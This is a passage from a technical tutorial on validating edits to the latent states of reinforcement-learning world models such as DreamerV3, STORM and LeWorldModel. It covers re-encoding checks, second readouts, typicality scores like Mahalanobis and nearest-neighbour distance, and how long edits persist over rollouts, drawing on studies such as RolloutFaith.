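The recurrent state h stays the same, so a different history can't explain a difference between the two latents. DreamerV2's z consists of 32 categorical codes, and a simple way to measure the difference is to count how many change. Since the model samples z′, some codes will change even without an edit. The researcher therefore needs to run the same test on unedited states to see how large a difference is normal.

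The decoded picture can be right even when the latent is wrong. Suppose the latent z has two numbers that both hold the ball's position b, from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. The paddle is in the middle.

```
natural states    z = (b, b)
decoder           draws the ball at z1
encoder           returns (b, b) for a ball drawn at b
policy            moves right if z1 + 3·z2 is positive, otherwise left
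```

The researcher wants to move the ball from left to right but changes only z1:

| State | Latent | Picture | Policy score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (−1, −1) | Ball on the left | −4 | Left |
| After the edit | (1, −1) | Ball on the right | −2 | Left |
| Re-encoded | (1, 1) | Ball on the right | 4 | Right |

The agent follows the ball, but mostly through z2, which still encodes "left" after the edit. Judging by the picture, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the ball, since the ball moved and the paddle still went left. The re-encoded latent differs from the edited one by (0, 2), which changes the policy score by 6.

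The size of the gap doesn't show whether it affects the policy's action. If the policy used only z1, the gap would still be 2, but the action would be the same for both latents. Running the policy on both the edited and the re-encoded latent shows whether the action changes.

The test checks z but not h. If the edit changed h, the encoder receives the same altered h and may produce a z that fits it.

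### When the encoder is at fault

A large gap can also come from the encoder. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn an encoder and a decoder together, much as Dreamer does. They found that the encoder often doesn't recover the latent that the decoder used to make an image. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a colored handwritten digit, the image drifted. Training constrains the encoder only on images in the dataset, not on images the decoder makes.

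An image with small flaws can look right to a person and still produce the wrong latent. Cemgil and colleagues trained a classifier to read the digit in an image from its latent, then changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the changes to fool the classifier. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 5.8%. Decoding errors aren't chosen to cause mistakes, so they should usually do less damage.

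Further training of the encoder can fix part of this problem. Cemgil and colleagues kept a trained decoder fixed and trained the encoder further on the decoder's samples, which raised accuracy under the same attack to 72.8%. A researcher could do this to a copy of a world model's encoder and use the copy only for the re-encoding test. The extra training should use only natural latents, because if it included edited ones, the copy might learn to return whatever edit it received, and every edit would pass the test.

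Even an ideal encoder leaves a gap when images are noisy. In the simplest linear case, the latent is one number z with a natural spread of 1, and the image is z plus noise with variance v. The best estimate of z from the image then shrinks toward zero:

```
z′ = z / (1 + v)

v = 0.1:    z = 1  →  z′ = 0.91,  gap 0.09
            z = 3  →  z′ = 2.73,  gap 0.27
v = 0:      z′ = z for every z
```

A larger edit can produce a larger gap even when nothing is wrong. With no noise, the gap is always zero, so even z = 1,000 passes.

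### Strange states that pass

The problem in the last line of that example is general. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. They argue that ReLU networks can do something similar. Beyond the edge of the data, their units stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one.

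They also found examples in a nonlinear network trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a latent of two numbers. They picked a point far from the latents of all the training images and decoded it. The picture shared some features with the digits but didn't look like any of them. When they passed it through the encoder and decoder, it came back almost unchanged, with an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any real digit was 8.47.

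In a second network, trained on 0s and 1s, a point between the two groups decoded to a mixture of both digits, and that mixture also came back almost unchanged. An edit that lands between two clusters of natural states could pass the same way.

Bouman and Heskes measured the error between images, not latents, so this isn't exactly the re-encoding test. The failures appeared in only some networks, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes came and went between rounds of training. This makes it hard to know in advance whether a particular model has the problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, also warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

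Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such failures before relying on an autoencoder. For a world model, that would mean looking for latents that lie far from natural ones but change little when decoded and re-encoded. Finding them requires a separate measure of how typical a latent is, such as the density scores in the next section.

### Checking with a different readout

A probe can't validate an edit made with that same probe. If a linear probe reads the ball's position as w · s, adding αw to the state s raises the reading by α‖w‖² for any w, even a random direction.

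A second probe can reveal the problem without any picture. In the two-number example, one probe can read the ball's position from z1 and another from z2, and both are perfect on natural states. After the edit to z1, they disagree, with the first reading +1 and the second −1.

Training a second probe of the same kind on different frames isn't enough. Ridge regression would again give z1 and z2 weights of about 0.5 each, so both probes would output about 0 after the edit. For a Dreamer-type model, it would be more useful to fit one probe to h alone and another to z alone, since the policy takes both as input. Other options are a small nonlinear network or an object detector run on the decoded picture, although the detector inherits the decoder's mistakes.

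Readouts can also share a bias from their training data. If every frame comes from an expert's games, each readout may partly predict the ball's position from the paddle's. Training the readouts on a beginner's games, where the two positions vary more independently, would reduce this bias.

### Somniloquy

A readout can also be in words. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, built Somniloquy, which turns a sequence of DreamerV3 latent states into a description of what the agent expects to do and what will happen. It learns from latent sequences paired with sentences that a rule-based program writes from the simulator's true state.

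Barker and Leonetti tested the translation on 16-step plans. They translated each plan, carried it out, and compared the translation with the program's description of what happened. The match was consistently close in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game, and good but more variable in a simulated kitchen. When the translation and the description disagree, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the translation or the world model was wrong.

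By default, training the translator also changes the world model, which makes the latent states easier to translate. That is a drawback for checking edits, because the translator's training has helped shape the states it decodes. Barker and Leonetti also trained a version that leaves the world model unchanged. It translated about as well, so it is the better choice for checking edits.

They also used translations as a reward. In a small grid world, they trained four policies inside the world model to reach states whose translation described the agent as having gone to, for example, the red key. All four then succeeded every time in the real environment. This is mildly reassuring, since a policy trained this way could have learned to exploit the translator's errors. But the policies could only reach states that the world model's own dynamics produced, and an edit can produce states well outside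 that range.

Somniloquy has the same weakness as an image decoder on unfamiliar states. It can use only words from the program's descriptions, which cover only situations that occurred, so it may well produce an ordinary sentence for an impossible state. It also reads several states together, so if a researcher edits one in the middle of a sequence, the translation may reflect the unedited states around it.

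## Measuring how typical the edited state is at each step of a rollout

A typicality score measures how far a latent state lies from the states the model reaches without edits. An unusual state can pass the decoding and re-encoding check, so a researcher also needs to compare the edited state with natural ones directly. A bad score shows only that the state is unusual. Whether that is a problem depends on the researcher's claim, as discussed earlier.

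There are five main kinds of score:

| Score | What it measures | Needs a new observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average natural state, allowing for spread and correlation | No |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | Distance from the closest stored natural states | No |
| Learned density | The probability density that a separate generative model gives the state | No |
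| Ensemble disagreement | How much several predictors differ about the next state | No |
| Prior-posterior divergence | How much an observation changes the model's estimate of z | Yes |

### Distance from the average state

Mahalanobis distance is the distance d that showed earlier why a probe direction can be less natural than a difference of means. If μ is the average natural state and Σ is the covariance of natural states, then:

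```
d(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )
```

For a single number, this is just how many standard deviations it lies from the average. In the earlier example, the positions of the ball and the paddle had a correlation of 0.9. If we write each position as a number of standard deviations from its average, two possible states have these distances:

```
d(1.5,  1.5) = √( 4.5 / 1.9 ) = 1.5
d(1.5, −1.5) = √( 4.5 / 0.1 ) = 6.7
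```

In both states, each position is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so checking one coordinate at a time would flag neither state. The second state is unusual because the ball and the paddle are on opposite sides. Natural states have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where the two positions match, but only 0.1 perpendicular to it.

The detector in Seldon's *Mahalanobis Distance*, a page of software documentation, lets the user choose how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to use, so it can ignore directions with little variance. In the example above, the first component accounts for 95% of the variance, but using it alone would give (1.5, −1.5) a distance of 0. Aadithiyan's edit to the confusion direction could also go undetected because it lies almost entirely outside the main directions of h.

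Outliers in the reference data can also make an unusual state look typical, because they inflate the covariance. The scikit-learn library offers a robust estimator that fits the covariance to the most tightly grouped part of the data. This helps if the data include glitches, but it may also treat rare, real situations as outliers, and those are often the ones a researcher wants to create.

### Why a cutoff of 2 fails in high dimensions

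About 95% of a single Gaussian variable's values lie within 2 standard deviations of the average, but in high dimensions almost no states lie that close. If the coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1, the squared distance from the average is a sum with one term per dimension, and each term averages 1. A typical state in a 192-dimensional Gaussian therefore lies about √192, or 13.9, from the average. About 98% of states lie between 12.2 and 15.5 from it, and the chance that a state lies within 2 is around 10⁻¹²², so a cutoff of 2 would flag essentially every natural state.

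The *reward-lens* detector described earlier, with its cutoff of 2, may have this problem. It measures Mahalanobis distance using a separate Gaussian for each attention or feedforward layer. The paper gives the cutoff "in σ units", but its formula doesn't scale the distance by the number of dimensions, and the *reward-lens* package page doesn't mention scaling either. The two reward models in the paper have 4,096-dimensional activations, so a typical Gaussian activation would lie about 64 from the average. If the code follows the formula, the detector flags nearly every activation, edited or not.

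With every activation flagged, the label "pernicious" would depend only on the size of the edit's effect. The library computes a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components labeled pernicious, and warns when it falls below 0.7. With 64 components, any 20 with large enough effects would trigger the warning, however natural the edited activations were.

The paper reports no detector results that would settle this, but a user could run the detector on unedited activations and count how many it flags. Dividing the distance by the square root of the number of dimensions wouldn't make 2 a good cutoff. A typical state would then score 1, but in 192 dimensions a state would need a raw distance of 27.7, twice the typical distance, to reach the cutoff. Setting the cutoff from the distances of natural states is safer.

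A distance over all dimensions can also miss a large change in one of them. Suppose an edit puts a state 4 standard deviations from the mean in one direction, and the state is typical in the other 191. Only about 1 in 16,000 natural states is that extreme in a given direction, but the overall distance would typically be about 14.4, well within the normal range. It would typically exceed 15.5 only if the edit put the state more than about 7 standard deviations from the mean. A researcher should therefore also score the edited directions separately.

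### Distance from the closest stored states

Mahalanobis distance works badly when natural states form separate clusters. The latent from the earlier example, which is always −1 or +1, has a mean of 0. That mean has the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance, even though the model never produces 0.

Nearest-neighbor distance handles this case better. The researcher stores many natural states and measures how far the edited state is from the closest one, or from the fifth closest to reduce noise. The value 0 is then at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbor, while natural values have neighbors at distance 0. For the categorical codes in a Dreamer-type model, the distance can be the number of codes that differ.

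The stored states should come from different episodes than the edited state. Otherwise, the closest stored state may be the unedited state, in which case any small edit would look natural whatever its direction.

This measure is also less reliable in high dimensions. In the 192-dimensional Gaussian, two independent natural states lie about 19.6 apart, but the average state lies only about 13.9 from each of them, so it looks more natural than real states do. The problem is smaller when natural states vary in only a few ways, because each state then has more close neighbors.

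### When unfamiliar inputs get a high density

A learned density model is a separate generative model trained on natural states. It can fit clusters and curves that a single Gaussian can't. Its obvious use is to flag states to which it assigns low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a type of model that gives exact densities, on one set of images and tested it on another. They measured the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

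| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the first gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A low-density cutoff would reject ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs before it rejected house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, which generates images one pixel at a time. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers.

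They traced the gap partly to the means and variances of the two datasets. Images with little variety can lie near the peak of the density even if the training data contained nothing like them. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that density tends to fall as images get more complex and proposed a score that corrects for complexity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

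These experiments used images, not latent states, but the same problem could plausibly occur with edited latents. If an edit accidentally erased the bricks in Breakout, the simpler state might get a higher density than the natural one.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) offers an explanation based on typical sets. The typical set is the region that contains nearly all the probability, and in high dimensions it can exclude the point of highest density. In the 192-dimensional Gaussian, the density at the mean is about 5 × 10⁴¹ times the density at a typical state, but the region near the mean has so little volume that states almost never occur there.

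Their test therefore checks whether an input's density is close to the densities natural inputs usually get, so it can flag inputs whose density is too high or too low. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the 2018 study.

The same idea suggests setting a lower limit on Mahalanobis distance as well as an upper one. The lower limit would catch an edit that replaced the whole latent state with the mean. But a state with a typical density can still be atypical, because every point at a Mahalanobis distance of 13.9 from this Gaussian's mean has the same density.

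### A Gaussian score for LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding model that Kabeli edited, seems well suited to a Gaussian score. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues trained it (*LeWorldModel*, 2026) with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes its 192-dimensional embeddings toward a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. The penalty projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard Gaussian. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) specifies that the penalty makes this comparison separately for each frame position in the training sequences.

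A Push-T frame, however, has only five degrees of freedom: two for the arm's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. The encoder computes each embedding from a single frame, so the embeddings lie on a surface of at most five dimensions, whereas a 192-dimensional Gaussian spreads out in all 192. A state drawn at random from that Gaussian would score as typical, but almost certainly no Push-T frame would produce it. This is a deduction from how the model works, not an experimental result.

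It may seem odd that such a thin surface could look Gaussian at all. Here is a constructed example in which one angle, θ, determines all 192 coordinates:

```
s(θ) = √2 · ( cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 96θ, sin 96θ )
```

If all angles are equally likely, each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, no two coordinates are correlated, and every state lies exactly √192 (about 13.9) from the average. Projections along most random directions also look close to Gaussian. Yet the states form a single closed curve. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate of the state at θ = 0 doesn't change its distance from the average, but no angle gives the resulting state.

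Nearest-neighbor distance would detect the flipped state. With 10,000 evenly spaced angles, neighboring stored states are about 0.5 apart, and the flipped state is 2.8 from the nearest stored state. Covering five degrees of freedom takes far more data, since even ten values of each would require 100,000 states.

LeWorldModel planned worse than two competing models on TwoRooms, and Maes and colleagues suggest that the task may vary in too few ways for the encoder to match a high-dimensional Gaussian. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that SIGReg constrains only the overall distribution of embeddings. This doesn't guarantee that different frames get different embeddings. A very bad Gaussian score would still be a reason to distrust an edited LeWorldModel state, but a typical score is weak evidence that some frame could produce that state.

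Rollouts add another difficulty, because SIGReg applies to the encoder's outputs but not the predictor's. Training with squared error pushes the predictor toward the average of the possible next embeddings, and averages vary less than the embeddings do. If the predictor could explain only half the variance, its outputs would typically lie about 9.8 from the overall average instead of 13.9. A rule that flags only large distances would therefore rate the vaguest predictions as the most typical. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a similar problem with predicting a single Gaussian. If the agent might go left or right, the prediction can average the two and center on an invalid state.

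### Disagreement between predictors

To measure ensemble disagreement, the researcher trains several next-state predictors on the same natural data, each from different random starting weights. The score is how much their predictions vary around the average prediction f̄:

```
disagreement(s, a) = (1/M) · Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a) ‖²
```

The predictors should agree on states like those in the training data, but training doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Berger and colleagues used this kind of disagreement score to pick their unusual starting states. The score can be computed at every step of a rollout because it doesn't require an observation.

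The predictors can also agree and all be wrong. For example, five linear predictors fitted to the same large dataset will make nearly identical predictions everywhere, including where the true dynamics depart from the linear fit. The score also measures only disagreement about what happens next. If an edit changes something that affects the policy but not the predictors' outputs, disagreement will stay low even though the agent's behavior changes.

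### Surprise needs an observation

In a Dreamer-type model, surprise is the divergence between the posterior and the prior, or how much the model's estimate of z changes once it sees the current image:

```
surprise = KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )
```

*Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) uses a simpler equivalent for joint-embedding models, measuring surprise as the squared error between the predicted next embedding and the actual one.

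Both versions need a new observation, which a rollout doesn't provide. Computing the posterior to compare with the prior requires x, and computing the actual embedding to compare with the prediction requires the next frame.

A partial substitute is −log p(z | h), which measures how unlikely a value of z is under the prior. At the moment of the edit, it can reveal that a z copied from a donor doesn't fit the recipient's h. It is much less useful afterwards because the model draws every later z from that same prior, so the score would look normal for that prior even if h were badly corrupted.

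Surprise can also be high after a good edit. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on sequences in which an object suddenly jumped to a random place. Surprise rose significantly in all three environments, whereas a sudden change of color had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. An edit that moves a ball from left to right is also a sudden jump, so even a perfect edit should cause high surprise when the next image matches it. If the real screen still shows the ball on the left, the surprise will instead reflect the conflict between the edit and the game.

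### Using surprise to reject bad observations

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used surprise to protect agents from faulty sensors. They found that DreamerV3's surprise grew with the amount of noise they added to its observations. When an agent has several sensors, their method looks for the set that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. They randomly hid some sensors during training because otherwise a missing sensor would cause surprise.

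Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and in CARLA, a driving simulator. The faults included random noise, glare, blocked views and delays, and at least one sensor always worked. In Safety Gymnasium, the method was consistently the most robust of those tested. In CARLA, it kept rewards high with up to five failed sensors. An agent trained on Gaussian noise handled that noise about as well as their agent, which had never trained on it.

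For agents with only one sensor, the researchers used reconstruction error instead of the prior-posterior divergence. The model encodes and decodes the image with h reset to its starting value, and the image fails if the error is above a cutoff set 5 standard deviations from the average error in the normal environment. If a denoised version also fails, the agent ignores the image and relies on its own predicted state. On a four-lane driving task in CARLA, this method gave the highest scores for every type of noise tested. A similar method for Cosmos, a video world model, raised an average quality score for its generated videos from 0.755 to 0.810 when the input videos were corrupted.

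These results are good evidence that the methods help agents cope with bad observations, but not that surprise can detect bad latent states. The method for several sensors assumes that h is roughly right and searches for the observations that fit it. If someone had edited h, this method might reject a working camera because its images contradicted the edit. The method for one sensor resets h, so it evaluates each image without any history and wouldn't flag a clear image in which the ball had jumped across the screen.

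A cutoff of 5 standard deviations also doesn't determine how many normal images fail. If the errors were Gaussian, almost none would, but with other distributions nearly 4% could. Counting the failures on separate normal data would give the actual rate.

### Tracking an edited rollout

Researchers should compare an edited rollout at each step with unedited rollouts at the same step, because unedited rollouts also drift. Suppose a researcher used the cutoff of 15.5 at every step, and unedited rollouts drifted to a typical distance of 15.5 by step 10. The test would then flag about half of the unedited rollouts at that step, so flagging an edited one would be only weak evidence that the edit had made it less typical.

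A better procedure is:

1. Collect unedited rollouts that match the edited ones in policy, in the observations supplied before the rollout, and in how the agent chooses actions. Split them into two groups, keeping each episode in one group.
2. Use the first group to fit a separate reference for each step k.
3. Score the second group at each step, and use those scores to set the upper and lower limits.
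4. Run each edited rollout alongside an unedited one from the same starting state, and record both scores at every step.
5. Measure how much of the intended change remains, since a score can return to normal simply because the model erased the edit.

The second group is necessary because a fitted score makes the states used to fit it look more typical than new ones. When a 192-dimensional Gaussian is fitted to 400 states, the typical distance is 13.8 for those states but 19.3 for new states from the same distribution. A limit based on the first number would flag nearly every new natural state. With 10,000 independent states, the distance for new states falls to about 14.0. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from a few episodes would not be enough.

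The limits should also account for the number of steps. If 1% of unedited states exceed the limit at each of 15 steps, up to 15% of unedited rollouts will exceed it at least once. One solution is to record each unedited rollout's most extreme value across all steps and set the limit so that only 1% of rollouts exceed it. This takes at least several hundred rollouts, because 1% of 100 is a single rollout.

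Where possible, the comparison should also account for history. Suppose the ball's position has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next, and an edit moves the ball from −1 to +1. Compared with all natural states, the new position is only 1 standard deviation from the average. But given the previous frame, a linear prediction puts the ball at −0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the new position is about 14 standard deviations from that prediction. For later steps, the researcher can start many unedited rollouts from the state just before the edit, with different random draws, and compare the edited rollout with those.

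A large distance here may only reflect the ball's jump, which the researcher intended. To look for unintended changes, the researcher can fit a regression that predicts the natural latent state from the ball and paddle positions, then score only the part of the edited state that the regression doesn't predict. In the two-number example, (1.5, −1.5) has an overall distance of 6.7 but no unpredicted part, because the edit was meant to produce that unusual combination. If the edit had also changed the bricks in a fuller latent state, that change would show up in the unpredicted part. The regression is least reliable for combinations that rarely occur in natural play, because it has to extrapolate to them.

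## How long an edit lasts once the model runs on its own

The model feeds each predicted state into its next prediction, so the change made by an edit can shrink, stay the same size or grow without further editing. Persistence is how much of the edit's intended effect remains after editing stops. For small edits, we can estimate persistence by treating the model's dynamics as linear near the unedited rollout.

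### What one step does to a change

Let δ_h be the difference between the edited and unedited states h steps after the edit, with the same actions and random draws in both rollouts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, use this approximation:

```
δ_{h+1} ≈ J_h · δ_h
δ_8     ≈ J_7 · J_6 · … · J_0 · δ_0
```

J_h is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each number in the next state changes when each number in the current state changes slightly. In the simplest case, every step multiplies a component of the change by the same factor:

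| Factor per step | After 1 step | After 4 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.46 | 2.1 |

After eight steps, the first component has practically disappeared, the second is mostly intact, and the third has doubled.

The approximation leaves out a remainder that can grow with the square of the change, so it works best for small edits and less well for larger ones, such as moving a ball across the screen. A researcher can test it by repeating the edit at half its size. If the dynamics are nearly linear, the effect should halve at every step of the rollout.

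Sampling also limits the approximation. In a Dreamer-type model, a small change to the probabilities for z usually leaves the sampled code the same if the random draw is the same, so the change doesn't affect the next step. Occasionally it flips the code, and the effect is suddenly large.

Researchers often summarize a Jacobian by its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) limits the spectral radius of the linear part of a world model's dynamics to keep errors from growing over a rollout. Smaller values shrink disturbances, while values near 1 preserve slowly changing information. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) proposes a related training penalty on the size of the Jacobian, because the spread of an initial error depends on that size, the error itself, and the length of the rollout.

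When either method suppresses a model's own errors, it may also suppress edits to the latents, because the dynamics multiply both by the same Jacobian.

A small spectral radius doesn't guarantee that a change shrinks right away. Suppose a state has two components, a and b, and the edit changes only b:

```
a_{h+1} = 0.5·a_h + 4·b_h
b_{h+1} = 0.5·b_h

step 0: (0, 1)    step 1: (4, 0.5)    step 2: (4, 0.25)    step 8: (0.25, 0.004)
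```

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but after one step the change is four times its original size and mostly in a, so a researcher who tracked only b would miss the growth. *Koopman Dreamer* rules out such growth in the linear part of its dynamics by building that part from blocks that only rotate and scale.

Rotation can also reverse an edit's sign. If an edit moves a swinging pendulum to the right, half a period later the pendulum will be to the left of its unedited position. The edit has persisted, but someone who measured only at that moment might conclude that it had the opposite of its intended effect.

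### Which part of the edit fades

An edit usually contains the intended change and some unintended changes. If each step multiplies the intended part by 0.97 and the unintended part by 0.5, then after eight steps 78% of the intended part remains and the unintended part is nearly gone, so decay has made the edit cleaner. If the factors were swapped, the intended part would be nearly gone and most of the unintended part would remain.

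The second case is quite plausible. Suppose an edit to the ball accidentally removes a brick. Bricks don't move, so a good world model should carry the gap forward almost unchanged, even if it quickly loses the change to the ball.

A typicality score can return to normal either because the model removed only the atypical part of the edit or because it erased the intended change too. To tell which happened, the researcher needs to track the two parts separately, for example with a readout of the ball's position for the intended change and the regression residual from the previous section for the atypical part.

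An unintended change that fades quickly can still have lasting effects. It might activate a hidden pathway at the first step and alter the agent's action, which would then affect the rest of the rollout.

### New observations and real convergence

Images that the model receives while it runs can also remove an edit. If the dynamics keep 97% of a change at each step but each new image removes half of what is left, 48.5% of the change survives each step and only 0.3% remains after eight steps. Without images, 78% would remain.

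If the screen still shows the ball on the left, we would want a world model to let that evidence override an edit that moved the ball. Running the model with observations measures how quickly this happens. To find out what the dynamics do to the edit on their own, the researcher has to run the model without observations.

Berger and colleagues measured both effects on four simulated control tasks. When rollouts started from unusual states, the model's error was high at first but fell as observations corrected the latent state. Without observations, the error kept growing. Even so, disagreement among the ensemble of predictors, which indicates how unfamiliar a state is to the model, soon dropped to the level seen in rollouts from ordinary states.

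They also found that rollouts without observations predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the real environment. They suspect that the familiar states rollouts drift toward tend to be ones where the agent does well. If so, an edit that puts the ball far from the paddle might fade as the rollout drifts back to a successful game, even though the agent wouldn't have had that success in the real environment.

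An edit's effect should sometimes fade, because the same difference would fade in the real environment. If the agent misses the ball in both the edited and unedited games, Breakout launches a new ball and the difference in the ball's position no longer matters. A good controller can also bring two differently tilted poles back to the same upright position. If differences in the real environment shrink to 90% of their size at each step, 43% should remain after eight steps, and a model that keeps 78% preserves too much.

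In chaotic environments, however, small differences should grow. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for physics simulations, warns that a model can look stable because it damps every disturbance, which is an error in a chaotic system. It adds that the Jacobian doesn't fully explain a model's errors over long rollouts, which also depend on systematic bias.

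### How RolloutFaith measures persistence

Yao and colleagues built RolloutFaith to test whether one edit to a world model still helps after the editing stops. They tested three world models, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which carry information forward in quite different ways. In the survival game Crafter, they scored how many map tiles the predicted image showed correctly. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, they scored how well the predicted cart and pole overlapped the real ones. In CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, they scored whether the model placed solid ground and empty space correctly.

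They also considered Breakout but couldn't measure the edits' effects there. A detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's 1,992. The STORM model came from an interrupted training run, which may partly explain its low rate. Still, anyone who wants to move the ball in a Dreamer-type model should first check that the model predicts one.

Each test starts with real frames, and the model then predicts four frames without edits. The edit happens while the model produces the next frame, called step 0. The model then predicts eight more frames on its own. An unedited rollout uses the same actions and random draws, so any difference between the two rollouts comes from the edit.

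This pairing matters because two unedited rollouts with different random draws would also diverge, and the researcher could mistake that divergence for an effect of the edit. Fixing the actions prevents the policy from undoing or amplifying the edit. A study of why an agent acts would eventually have to let the policy respond, but it helps to measure the world model's own dynamics first.

RolloutFaith reports two numbers. If q(h) is the accuracy of the predicted frame h steps after the edit, then:

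```
immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)
sustained gain = average over h = 1, …, 8 of [ q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h) ]
```

The test set has 229 events from 133 separate episodes or levels, and each model runs every event with three sets of random draws. Yao and colleagues average the results within each episode or level first, so that one with two events doesn't count twice.

### How long a good correction lasts

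Before testing practical editors, Yao and colleagues measured how much a very good edit could achieve. They used reference patching, which replaces an activation with the one the model computes when it receives real observations. In DreamerV3 and STORM, the patch changes the probabilities from which the model samples z, but not its memory. In DIAMOND, the patch changes one block of the image network during all three noise-removal passes for a frame.

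In one CoinRun event, reference patching raised STORM's terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%, a gain of 24.2 points. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so 8.7 points, or about a third of the gain, remained. Seeing this requires a comparison with the unedited rollout, because accuracy with the edit had by then fallen below the original 72.2%.

Yao and colleagues chose this event because it illustrates decay well. STORM's average gain on CoinRun was 6.2 points at first and 2.7 points at step 8, so the average gain was much smaller, but a similar share of it survived. The table gives the average gains from reference patching for all nine combinations, in percentage points, with the best of the ten practical editors for comparison:

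| Model | Task | Reference, step 0 | Reference, average of steps 1–8 | Reference, step 8 | Best editor, average of steps 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 3.22 |
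| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 0.44 |

Reference patching had a positive sustained gain in all nine combinations and beat the best practical editor in eight. From step 0 to step 8, its gain shrank in six combinations and grew in three. Yao and colleagues report a decline in five because they leave out step 0 and compare average gains over the first one, two, four and eight steps after the edit. By that measure, the gain for STORM on Cartpole held steady.

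DIAMOND's gain on Cartpole roughly doubled, much like the component that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. But these gains measure differences in accuracy, not the size of a change in the latent state, so a gain can grow because the unedited rollout gets worse while the edited one stays accurate.

Persistence also depends on the actions that follow the edit. For STORM on Crafter, the sustained gain from reference patching was 2.24 points when the later actions varied little and 4.81 when they varied more. This fits the linear approximation, in which every Jacobian depends on the action at that step. A study of only one action sequence could therefore mislead readers about how long edits last.

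The reference also has to be current. When Yao and colleagues edited DreamerV3 on Crafter using reference images from eight steps earlier, accuracy at step 0 fell by 0.48 points, though the edit still had a sustained gain of 0.42. The activation they swapped in was real and about the usual size, so even a real activation can lower accuracy immediately if it comes from the wrong time step.

### Ten practical editors

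Reference patching requires knowing the right change in advance, so it isn't a practical way to edit. The ten practical editors estimate that change from training examples. Two add average differences between states, and two use probe directions. Three predict how far to move along a few main directions, including one adapted from Liu and Chen's low-rank patch. One is a version of distributed alignment search, and one moves along a path through observed activations. The last, LoReFT, learns a small set of directions and a rule for setting the values along them.

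Most of the effects Yao and colleagues reported were small, and many were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the sustained gain was lower on the test set than on the validation set they had used to choose the editor's settings. In 25, an edit that helped on the validation set did harm on the test set.

Some decline was inevitable, because the settings that score best in validation do so partly by luck. The datasets were also small, with 15 to 36 training events per task. The results are therefore good evidence that these editors don't transfer well when trained on little data, but they don't rule out better results with more data.

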